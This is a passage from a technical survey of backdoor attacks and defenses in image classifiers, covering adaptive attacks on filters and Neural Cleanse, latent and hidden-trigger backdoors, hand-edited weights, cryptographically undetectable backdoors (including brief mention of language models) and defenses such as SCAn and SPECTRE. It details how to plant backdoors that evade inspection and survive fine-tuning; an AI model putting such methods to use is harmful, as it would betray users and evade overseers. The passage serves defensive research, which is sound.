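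Against the adaptive attack, the spectral filter did about as well on CIFAR-10 as removing images at random. Poisoned images made up 31% of the target class, and the filter removed 1.5 times that many images, or a little under half the class. Removing the same number at random would have left about 54% of the poisoned images, while the filter left 47% with VGG and 63% with DenseNet.

### Whether the filtering tests were fair

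Neither filter's threat model includes an attacker who controls training. Both filters use representations from a network that the user has trained herself. Tan and Shokri instead took representations from the attacker's finished model, used them to filter the data, and then trained a new network on what remained.

The poisoned images in these tests were ordinary images with a white square in the corner. A user who trained her own network on them would have been in the same position as the defender in the "ordinary attack" columns, where both filters worked. The 97.3% therefore applies only to someone who has the poisoned dataset and could train on it, but relies on the attacker's model to find the poisoned images. This could happen if she downloads a model and its dataset together, but a trainer who only has to return a model has no reason to include the poisoned images.

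In other respects the tests favored the defender. She knew the true share of poisoned data, which a user of spectral signatures normally has to guess. For activation clustering, Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster with more poison, so she did not have to identify it.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can work without latent separability. Tan and Shokri removed the separability by changing how the model was trained, which an attacker who can only poison data cannot do.

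The pruning test was fairer, since Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for a user who receives a finished model. Tan and Shokri even assumed that the user had reconstructed the trigger perfectly. With VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the adaptive backdoor left the network only 20% accurate, when guessing would give 10%. To resist pruning, the attacker had to train for 1,000 passes over the data, compared with 30 to evade the filters.

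They also designed an attack that targets only this pruning rule. The rule removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images, so the attacker retrains the network until its backdoor neurons give the same signals at a tiny fraction of their former strength. This shrinks the differences in activation, so the user prunes other neurons first. With DenseNet on traffic signs, pruning made accuracy collapse and raised the attack success rate, because fewer other signals remained to outweigh the faint backdoor signals.

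Tan and Shokri reported pruning results for only two of their four combinations of data and network, because pruning had failed on the other two even against the ordinary attack. In one of those, accuracy fell below 40% before pruning removed the backdoor. They did not test unlearning, the most successful repair in the Neural Cleanse experiments.

### A target class that the inspected model does not have

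Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label the model can output, so it assumes that the attacker's target is one of those labels. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack for transfer learning, which they call a latent backdoor, whose target is not one of the model's output labels.

The attacker publishes a model that recognizes, for example, celebrities. The victim downloads this "teacher" model, keeps most of its layers frozen, and trains the last one or two on her own employees' faces to get a "student" model. The attacker wants the student to mistake anyone who wears the trigger for a particular employee. He has no access to the student or its training data, only a few photos of that employee. He prepares the teacher as follows:

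1. He gives the teacher a new final layer and retrains it on the photos of his target and on images of other people.
2. He picks a position and shape for the trigger, then searches for colors that make any stamped image produce nearly the same activations as the target's photos. He measures this at an inner layer that he expects the victim to freeze.
3. He adjusts the teacher's weights so that the match gets even closer, while keeping the ordinary loss low.
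4. He puts the original final layer back, so the published model has no label for the target.
5. He publishes the model and recommends which layers to freeze, as honest publishers also do.

The victim completes the backdoor herself when she trains the student to recognize the employee. The student learns to connect the activations that his images produce at the inner layer with his name. Stamped images produce the same activations there, so the student gives them his name too.

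After transfer learning, the trigger in BadNets had only lowered accuracy. Yao and colleagues tied the trigger to activations instead of a label, and the student model put 96.6% of stamped images in the target class for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. The attack used at most 50 images of the target class. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. On unstamped images, the student was slightly more accurate than one trained from a clean teacher in three of the four tasks. For faces, its accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, a drop the victim might notice if she had a clean teacher for comparison.

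The attacker can also choose a target before anyone needs a model that recognizes that person. Yao and colleagues imagine someone who plants backdoors for several politicians and waits to see which of them becomes president. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets in one teacher model, and was still 60% with nine.

A user who runs Neural Cleanse on the teacher can't find the backdoor, because the teacher doesn't have the target label. She can run it on the student, which has the label. Yao and colleagues did this and report that the reversed trigger looked very different from the real one. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the method fails, because the reversed triggers for Wang and colleagues' trojan models also looked nothing like the originals, yet detection and unlearning still worked. Yao and colleagues do not report whether the target label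 stood out in the student or whether unlearning worked.

Filtering the student's training data would not help either, since that data is clean. Fine-pruning the student weakened the backdoor only when it also greatly reduced accuracy. Blurring every input had the same problem, and accuracy had fallen below 65% by the time the attack success rate was under 20%.

The attack's success rate did fall to 0% when the victim also retrained layers earlier than the one with the backdoor. But the victim doesn't know which layer that is, and people use transfer learning because they lack the data to retrain a whole network well. The attacker's choice of layer is also limited, because in these experiments the attack became much weaker if he put the backdoor earlier than the last convolutional layer or the first layer after it. A user able to retrain a few convolutional layers would have been safe, at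 least from this version of the attack.

### Tampered code and hand-edited weights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe a victim who trains her own model on data she trusts, but with open-source code that an attacker has altered. The attacker never sees her data or her model. His code changes only the loss calculation, adding triggered images during training. She has no particular reason to use a backdoor defense.

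The added code can also prepare the model for inspection. At each step, it runs a search like Neural Cleanse's and trains the model to give the correct label despite whatever pattern the search finds. On ImageNet, the backdoor then worked on 99.94% of triggered images, and accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Neural Cleanse found a larger mask than in a model without a backdoor.

The small trigger still works on this model. But the search moves step by step from a starting pattern, and this training has removed the small patterns the search would otherwise reach. So a defender can miss a trigger even when it is as small as Neural Cleanse assumes.

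A malicious trainer can also add a backdoor without any training, by editing the weights of a finished network directly. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) find neurons that the network hardly needs, strengthen their response to the trigger and connect them to the target label. They also set the neurons' biases so that clean images leave them inactive, which protects the neurons from fine-tuning for the reason Liu and colleagues gave.

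After fine-pruning that lowered accuracy by 5%, these hand-edited backdoors still worked on at least 81% of triggered images. They survived better than backdoors made by ordinary poisoning on photographs of house numbers, but worse on CIFAR-10, where their success rate was 81% to 90%, compared with 93% to 98% for ordinary ones. Fine-pruning would therefore have failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attacker.

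Hong and colleagues believe that no defense can stop every such attack. They compare a received network to a compiled program from an untrusted supplier. A virus scanner can recognize known malicious code, but no tool can find all new malicious code. They argued only by analogy, but others soon proved a version of their claim.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell a service that tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get approved.

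They define a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

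A black-box tester can only submit inputs to a model and read the outputs, while a white-box tester has the model's full description, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can. A backdoor that escapes white-box testing therefore gives the attacker a stronger guarantee than one that escapes only black-box testing.

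#### Any model, for a tester who sees only outputs

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in any reasonable time, even after seeing many valid ones.

The trainer starts from any classifier h and reads each input as three parts: a long part w, one bit y and a short part σ. He builds a new classifier that works like this:

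- if σ is a valid signature for the message (w, y), the output is whatever y specifies
- otherwise, the output is h(w, y, σ)

To get the answer he wants, the trainer sets y, signs (w, y) with his secret key and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, he changes at most n + 1 positions of the input, which is a small fraction if the input is long.

An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, so the new classifier agrees with h on nearly every input. To find an input where they differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Having all the weights doesn't help her, because they contain only the public key. Trigger inversion therefore can't work. The trigger also depends on w, so Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to find. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

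The result does not cover a user who inspects the model's internals for anything odd. Goldwasser and colleagues say she may be able to find something, because the network contains a circuit that checks signatures. They show that such a circuit can be as shallow as four layers, which might make it look more natural, but they have no proof that it would escape notice. The proof also does not account for the protection a user gets by fixing the number of neurons in each layer, as the user in BadNets does. The trainer would then have to fit the circuit into the network she ordered.

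#### Certain one-layer models, for a tester who sees everything

The white-box result covers much simpler models. In a random Fourier feature model, the training algorithm draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random and never changes them. It trains only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where the gᵢ are random vectors from a normal distribution and the bᵢ are random constants.

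A malicious trainer runs this algorithm exactly as written, on the right data, but draws the gᵢ from another distribution. He first picks a secret vector s. He then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, he adds s to an input. The angle in every cosine then shifts by almost exactly an odd multiple of π:

cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

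Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

In directions perpendicular to s, the vectors follow a normal distribution. Along s they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Telling this distribution from a normal one without knowing s is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore also solve these lattice problems, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can, even on a quantum computer. If that assumption holds, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one random hidden layer of ordinary neurons, based on a different hard problem.

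This backdoor's trigger is the same vector s for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get s and use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

The larger limit is that the white-box proof does not cover networks in which training changes all the layers, as it does in most networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this restriction helps the proof. If everyone knows the distribution that honest weights come from, there is a clear standard for a clean model. Nobody has such a standard for the weights of a trained deep network.

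The same paper describes work by Kalavasis and colleagues that plants undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This still takes too much computation to be practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the guarantees to pre-trained image classifiers. It also describes a backdoor for language models that someone with all the weights can't trigger without the key, though they might notice that the model has been altered. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, under which even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

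### Surviving further training

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still hope to remove it by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that a network's weights could be set so that a backdoor survives fine-tuning, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can build such a network.

He takes any network, makes three copies and places them side by side. A new output neuron takes a majority vote of the copies, each of which outputs 0 or 1:

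v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Changing a single weight inside one copy can change at most that copy's vote. The other two still agree, so the output stays the same. Small changes to the output neuron's weights don't affect the output either. Fine-tuning measures how a small change to each weight separately would change the loss, and here none of those changes affects it. The gradient is exactly zero for every loss and dataset, so the network never changes, however long she trains it.

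This attack would be easy to spot in practice, because the network is three times the necessary size and a user who fine-tunes it would see that none of the weights change. The theorem also covers only gradient-based training. If the user added enough random noise to all the weights before fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues had suggested, two copies could change their votes at once.

In most natural versions, the signature backdoor needs no copies. The circuit that checks signatures gives the same negative answer on every input the user has, so it adds no error for training on those inputs to correct. Fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons unchanged for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

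### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggested a method in which the user makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, that change hardly affects the average. But an attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can make a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model worse on ordinary inputs.

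Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Averaging relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one in question, but a malicious trainer can make the model wrong about all of them while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary test data.

They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. Each step uses random-looking numbers, so it no longer matters if the program is always wrong about x + y. All three steps are right about 61% of the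 time (0.85³), and repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same trick can work on a classifier or predictor if its correct answers follow a suitable rule. If they are close to a linear function of the input, the user can compute the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on other inputs. She chooses these inputs so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model must be right about most such inputs to have passed her accuracy test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for functions close to linear or polynomial ones. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

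They guarantee that she gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that these answers are accurate on average. They assume nothing about the received model that she can't check. All their assumptions concern the task, which is also the main limitation. Nobody knows a simple formula that turns pixels into the name of a traffic sign, so the proofs don't cover the image classifiers that the early defenses were designed for. The four researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

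### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for something else. Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, their defender only has to decide whether a particular input triggers it. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from an agreed class and a distribution of inputs.
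2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger here is one whole input, not a pattern that works on many inputs. It has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would succeed too easily.

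A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000, for example, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 1,000 for the defender to win almost every time.

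To see why she can't do better, suppose the attacker uses only d inputs that the class can label in every way, and labels them at random. He then inserts the backdoor by changing the label of x*. The result is another random labeling, so she can't tell from it which label he changed.

When ε is small enough, she can win by learning. She labels a modest number of random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered labels. She repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's answer. She needs typical inputs but no correctly labeled data from a trusted source.

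With realistic computing power, whether a defense exists depends on the class of models. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defense exists. For decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, the defense takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so probably no efficient defense works on every network. Networks produced by ordinary training may be an easier class, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

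### Checking the training instead of the model

Hong and colleagues and Goldwasser and colleagues both suggest that the user ask the trainer to prove how he produced the model. Cryptographic methods let one party prove to another that it ran a given computation correctly. If the trainer had to prove that he ran the user's algorithm on her data, he could no longer add stamped images, change the loss or edit the weights.

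A malicious trainer could still plant the Fourier backdoor, because he follows the algorithm exactly except when he draws the random numbers. To prevent this, the user would have to supply those numbers herself or take part in generating them. Producing the proof also takes considerably more work than the training. Hong and colleagues add that fast hardware introduces small random differences into the arithmetic, so even an honest trainer may not get exactly the same weights twice.

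This protection suits a user who outsources only the computing, as in BadNets. It helps much less if she pays for expertise or downloads a finished model, because she has no training procedure of her own that she could require the trainer to follow.

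## From 2019, poisoned data stops standing apart inside the network

Tan and Shokri hid their poisoned images from the data filters by changing how the network was trained. When a user receives only data and trains the network herself, an attacker has to hide the poisoned images using only the images and labels he contributes. Chen and colleagues, who designed activation clustering, had seen no obvious way to do this, but other researchers found several between 2019 and 2022.

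### Triggered images with correct labels

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, first looked at why ordinary poisoned data stands out. They put a small square on 200 images of German traffic signs from one source class, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them as another class, the target. The trained network gave the target label to 99.6% of marked signs from the source class and 54.6% of marked signs from all classes. When they put the square on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, 98.7% got the target label. The network was responding to the square almost regardless of the rest of the picture. Marked images therefore had representations similar to one another but different from those of clean images in the target class.

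Their attack, called TaCT, creates a source-specific backdoor, which the square activates only in images from the source class. Besides the mislabeled images from that class, the attacker adds cover images, which come from a few other classes and carry the square but keep their correct labels. A network that responded to the square alone would get the cover images wrong, so training pushes it to respond to the square together with features of the source class. In one of their examples, the trigger makes a face-recognition system mistake a crooked system administrator for the CEO but has no effect when other people wear it.

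The attack needs few cover images. With 2% mislabeled images and 0.1% cover images in the training set, the network misclassified 97.0% of marked images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, those rates were 98.0% and 4.7%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%.

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks with TaCT backdoors, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 different triggers. For activation clustering, they used the silhouette score to decide which classes were poisoned. With ordinary backdoors, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes flagged no clean ones, but with TaCT, catching 95% meant also flagging 77.5% of the clean classes, or 21.1% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues had recommended exclusionary reclassification instead of the silhouette score, but that test also depends on clusters that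 separate poisoned from clean images, which 2-means no longer produced under TaCT.

Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on images of every class, so it was bound to have trouble. It flagged the target label in 89 of the 1,376 networks (6.5%) and flagged 5.4% of the labels without a backdoor, so the user could learn almost nothing from a flag. Wang and colleagues had suggested searching each pair of source and target labels separately, but Tang's group ran the standard search.

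### SCAn compares each class with the others

Tang and colleagues also proposed a defense, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer). A class poisoned by TaCT still contains two kinds of image, but the clean images vary so much that the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Knowing how images within one class normally vary would help a defender separate them, so SCAn learns this from all the classes together.

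SCAn treats a representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + ε

Here μₜ is the same for every image in class t, and ε covers everything else, such as lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same way whoever they are, so this seems reasonable for faces, and it may also hold for traffic signs. The user then takes these steps:

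1. She runs a small clean sample through the network and estimates S, the covariance matrix of ε, which describes how much images of one class vary in each direction.
2. For each class in the suspect data, she splits the images into two groups at random and estimates the mean of each group, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. She computes the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), reassigns each image according to which side of the midpoint it lies on, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
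4. She measures how much better two groups describe the class than one does.
5. She flags the classes where the improvement is unusually large, using the median absolute deviation as Neural Cleanse does.

The measure in step 4 is

Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

where the sum is over the images in the class and μⱼ is the mean of the group that the image belongs to. Each term is a squared distance. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which images normally vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. A gap between poisoned and clean images then counts for more if it lies in a direction where clean images hardly differ.

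Against TaCT, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes flagged only 0.15% of the clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. In these tests the user had 1,000 clean images. In another test on traffic signs, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

Unlike activation clustering and spectral signatures, SCAn needs a clean sample to filter out poisoned data. Like Neural Cleanse, it also struggles when an attack has many target labels. With a clean sample of 1% of the data, it began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each for a different label. With a clean sample of 18%, it could handle 21 target labels among the 43 classes. When more than half of the labels were targets, the attack began to fail. On ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy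 fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

Tang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using a program that repeatedly adjusted the trigger, retrained the network and checked SCAn's result. The program had made no progress after 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors. This is some evidence that SCAn is hard to evade by changing the trigger's appearance. Other researchers later evaded it by changing which images carry the trigger and how they are labeled.

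### Poison without a visible trigger

A TaCT attacker still has to submit mislabeled images with a visible mark on them, which someone who checks the data by eye could find. The attacker in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* avoids both. His victim downloads a network trained on ImageNet and retrains only the last layer on pictures collected from the web. Suppose he wants her network to call a marked airplane a dog. He makes each poisoned image z from a dog picture t and an airplane picture s̃ that carries the trigger:

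minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² while changing no pixel of t by more than 16 out of 255

Here f gives the activations in the layer just before the one the victim will retrain. The image z still looks like a dog, and the attacker labels it as a dog, but inside the network it resembles a marked airplane. When the victim trains the last layer to call z a dog, she also teaches it to call marked airplanes dogs. The trigger appears in none of her data, and the attacker first shows it when he uses the backdoor.

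To make the trigger work on new pictures and in any position, the attacker optimizes many poisoned images together. In each round, he picks random airplane pictures, puts the trigger at a random place on each, and pairs each with the poisoned image closest to it inside the network. He then adjusts the poisoned images to bring the two images in each pair closer together there. Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes.

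In tests on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, he added 100 such images to 800 clean ones in the target class. Accuracy on marked source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%. Ordinary BadNets poisoning, with visible triggers and wrong labels, lowered accuracy on marked source images about as much, to 42.4%. But these networks only had to choose between two classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63% of the time with 1,000.

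The attack also relies on knowing which layers the victim leaves unchanged. In a variant, the attacker matched activations at an earlier layer. The victim's network then classified marked images correctly 50% of the time if she retrained one layer and 65% if she retrained three. These experiments do not cover a user who trains her whole network from scratch, the case that Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had assumed.

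Spectral signatures give little help to the user who downloaded the network. In each of the ten pairs, the filter had to search only the poisoned class, where 100 of the 900 images were poisoned. It removed 135 images each time, which included 55 of the poisoned ones in one pair, 8 in another and none in the rest. Removing 135 at random would have caught about 15. In most pairs, the poisoned images were therefore closer to the class average than many of the clean ones, at least along the direction the filter measures.

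One reason may be that the user trained so little of the network. Tran and colleagues expected training to amplify the trigger's effect on the representation. But if the user trains only the last layer, the representations that feed into it stay as they were in the downloaded network, so training can't amplify the trigger's effect on them.

### Why SPECTRE rescales the data

The direction in which a class varies most is often unrelated to the poison. The hidden-trigger attack is an extreme case of this weakness, which Hayase and colleagues had also seen with plain colored pixels. Their filter, SPECTRE, corrects for it in much the same way as SCAn, but estimates the normal variation from the suspect class itself, so it needs no clean sample.

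Suppose the clean images in a class have a variance of 100 in direction A, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, and a variance of 1 in direction B. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and lie 10 units away in direction B, which raises the variance in B to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75. Direction A still has the largest variance, so spectral signatures uses it and removes images with odd backgrounds.

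SPECTRE divides out the clean variation, a step called whitening. The variance in A becomes 1 while the variance in B stays at 5.75, so B stands out. But the user has to know the variance of the clean images alone. If she used the variance of the whole class, she would also divide B by 5.75 and hide the poison. SPECTRE therefore needs robust statistics to estimate the clean variance from the poisoned class.

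Whitening also repairs the argument behind spectral signatures. Tran and colleagues' lemma compares the gap between the groups against the largest variance either group has in any direction. After whitening, the clean variance is the same in every direction, so a large variance in the backgrounds no longer matters.

The robust estimate has a mathematical guarantee only if the clean representations follow a normal distribution and the number of examples is at least roughly the square of the number of dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 tests, each representation had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean images, which is far too few. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to k dimensions. This step may lose the direction with the poison if k is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. In one case, the method failed completely with k = 60, which Hayase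 and colleagues call a moderate choice, so they wrote an algorithm to choose k.

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each example h the score

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, poison included, I is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. For perfectly whitened clean data, Σ would equal I, so Σ − I represents what the poison has added. With α = 0, the score depends only on the example's distance from the center, regardless of direction. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the direction with the largest variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

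The combined score helps because different attacks leave different traces. With 500 poisoned images and one colored pixel, scoring by distance from the center missed 3 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction missed 118, and the combined score missed none. With 250 poisoned images divided between two pixels, the three scores missed 69, 97 and 30 respectively.

### Poison designed to blend in

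Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who only alters data can avoid leaving a separate group. They began with six published attacks on CIFAR-10, including the BadNets patch, a faint picture blended into the whole image, and TaCT. In all six, the poisoned and clean images of the target class formed visibly separate groups, though for TaCT this required the user to train with the usual random changes to her images. So latent separability fairly described the attacks that existed then.

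They give two explanations for the separation. The trigger may produce such a strong signal that it outweighs everything else in the image. Or the network may learn a shortcut for triggered images that is unrelated to how it classifies the rest. An attacker who wants to avoid separation would therefore need to weaken the signal and make the network use the trigger and the image content together.

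Their attacks do this with two changes to the data:

- The attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes, and then gives only some of them the target label. The others keep their correct labels. He chooses between the two at random, so no simple rule tells the network when the trigger matters, and it has to rely on details of the individual images as well.
- The attacker uses weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than he will use later. Otherwise the correctly labeled images would teach the network to ignore the trigger too often.

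In TaCT, the cover images come from particular classes, so the network can learn the rule "trigger plus source class". In the new attacks, images with and without the target label come from the same classes.

One version, Adaptive-Blend, cuts a faint picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each poisoned image. To use the backdoor, the attacker blends in the whole picture, slightly more strongly. The other version, Adaptive-Patch, puts one of four half-transparent patches on each poisoned image, and the attacker later uses two solid patches together. Both versions give 150 of the poisoned images the target label. Adaptive-Blend adds 150 that keep their correct labels, and Adaptive-Patch adds 300. The attacker needs no access to the user's network and does not fit the triggers to it.

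The table gives the attack success rate after applying each filter and retraining, averaged over three runs. The share of poisoned images the filter removed is in brackets.

| Filter | BadNets patch | Ordinary blend | TaCT | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% (98%) | 58.6% (54%) | 96.4% (63%) | 62.0% (13%) | 93.1% (10%) |
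| Activation clustering | 1.1% (100%) | 87.8% (0%) | 65.2% (33%) | 76.0% (0%) | 97.5% (0%) |
| SCAn | 1.0% (99%) | 87.8% (0%) | 0.5% (100%) | 78.2% (0%) | 97.5% (0%) |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% (100%) | 5.7% (96%) | 1.7% (100%) | 69.0% (7%) | 94.8% (0%) |

The two filters from 2018 had trouble even with attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Of the six older attacks, activation clustering stopped only the BadNets patch, and spectral signatures stopped that and one other. Poisoned and clean data did form separate groups, but these filters often failed to find them. Only SPECTRE stopped all six, and no filter stopped the two new attacks.

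Hiding the poison this way lowers the attack's success rate, at least for Adaptive-Blend. Without the correctly labeled images, the attack works 89.0% of the time before filtering, but SPECTRE removes 67% of the poison and cuts the success rate to 9.1%. With 450 correctly labeled images, SPECTRE finds none of the poison, but the attack works only 56.5% of the time even before filtering. The attacker also needs the weaker, varied triggers. With the same full trigger in training and in use, filtering lowers the success rate from 52.1% to 32.5%.

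The attacker can't use much poison either. With 1,000 images carrying the target label, the attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labeled images. Qi and colleagues also looked for the boundary that best separates poisoned from clean images, using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender doesn't have. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but some difference always remained. The researchers left open whether an attacker who only alters data can make the groups completely indistinguishable.

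### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that looking for outliers is the wrong approach in general, even if a better filter might find the remaining difference. The methods SPECTRE borrows from robust statistics can find bad data because they assume something specific about good data, such as that it roughly follows a normal distribution. Nobody can describe the distribution of photographs this way. To remove pictures of cats with hats pasted on by an attacker but keep ordinary pictures of tennis balls, a defender therefore needs a further assumption about what attackers do.

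Existing defenses make different assumptions about poisoned data. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume latent separability, meaning that the network represents poisoned and clean images differently enough to tell them apart. Qi's attacks violate this assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Other methods assume that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones, which can be false if the poisoned images are correctly labeled. Some methods guarantee that no attack using fewer than a certain number of images can succeed, but they assume that every useful feature appears in more images than that, and many features are rare.

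Khaddaj and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as assuming a small ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), but the original method uses the L1 norm of the mask (the plain sum). The difference matters for faint triggers, which can have a small ℓ2 norm but a large L1 norm. A solid 4×4 square has an L1 norm of 16 and an ℓ2 norm of 4, while a mask with the value 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels of a small image has an L1 norm of 102 and an ℓ2 norm of only 3.2.

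Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they take a feature, such as a hat, and consider networks trained on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average confidence of these networks in the given label of images with the feature, when exactly k training images had it. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

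A working backdoor should be strong by this definition. Networks give marked images the target label when trained with all the poisoned images but not when trained with none, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

The user doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method looks for groups of images that affect one another:

1. It trains 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset and records how confident each one is about every image.
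2. For each image, it fits a linear formula that predicts this confidence from which other images were in the training set. The weights of the formula show how much each training image helps.
3. It searches for a group of images that strongly help one another but are not especially helped by the rest. Finding the best group would take too long, so it starts from many random groups and swaps images in and out while this improves the result.
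4. It removes the images that turn up most often in such groups, usually 10% of the dataset.

The method worked in all eight settings tested, including four with correctly labeled poison. In those four, undefended networks classified 42% to 76% of marked images correctly. Networks trained on the filtered data classified about 84% correctly, roughly the same as for clean images. Spectral signatures also did well in three of the four, at 83% to 86%, but failed against most of the mislabeled poison.

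In one setting, the assumption at first seemed false. With 5% of the data poisoned, even half of the dataset contained enough marked images for the backdoor to work fully. Adding another marked image changed nothing, so the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned.

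They defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger, and a defense would have no reason to remove the attacker's instead. This is a good reason to call the strongest feature the "backdoor", but it helps the user less, because an attacker only needs a feature that he can add to an image at will and that works often enough. Qi's attacks deliberately weaken the trigger's signal, and some of them still work after filtering.

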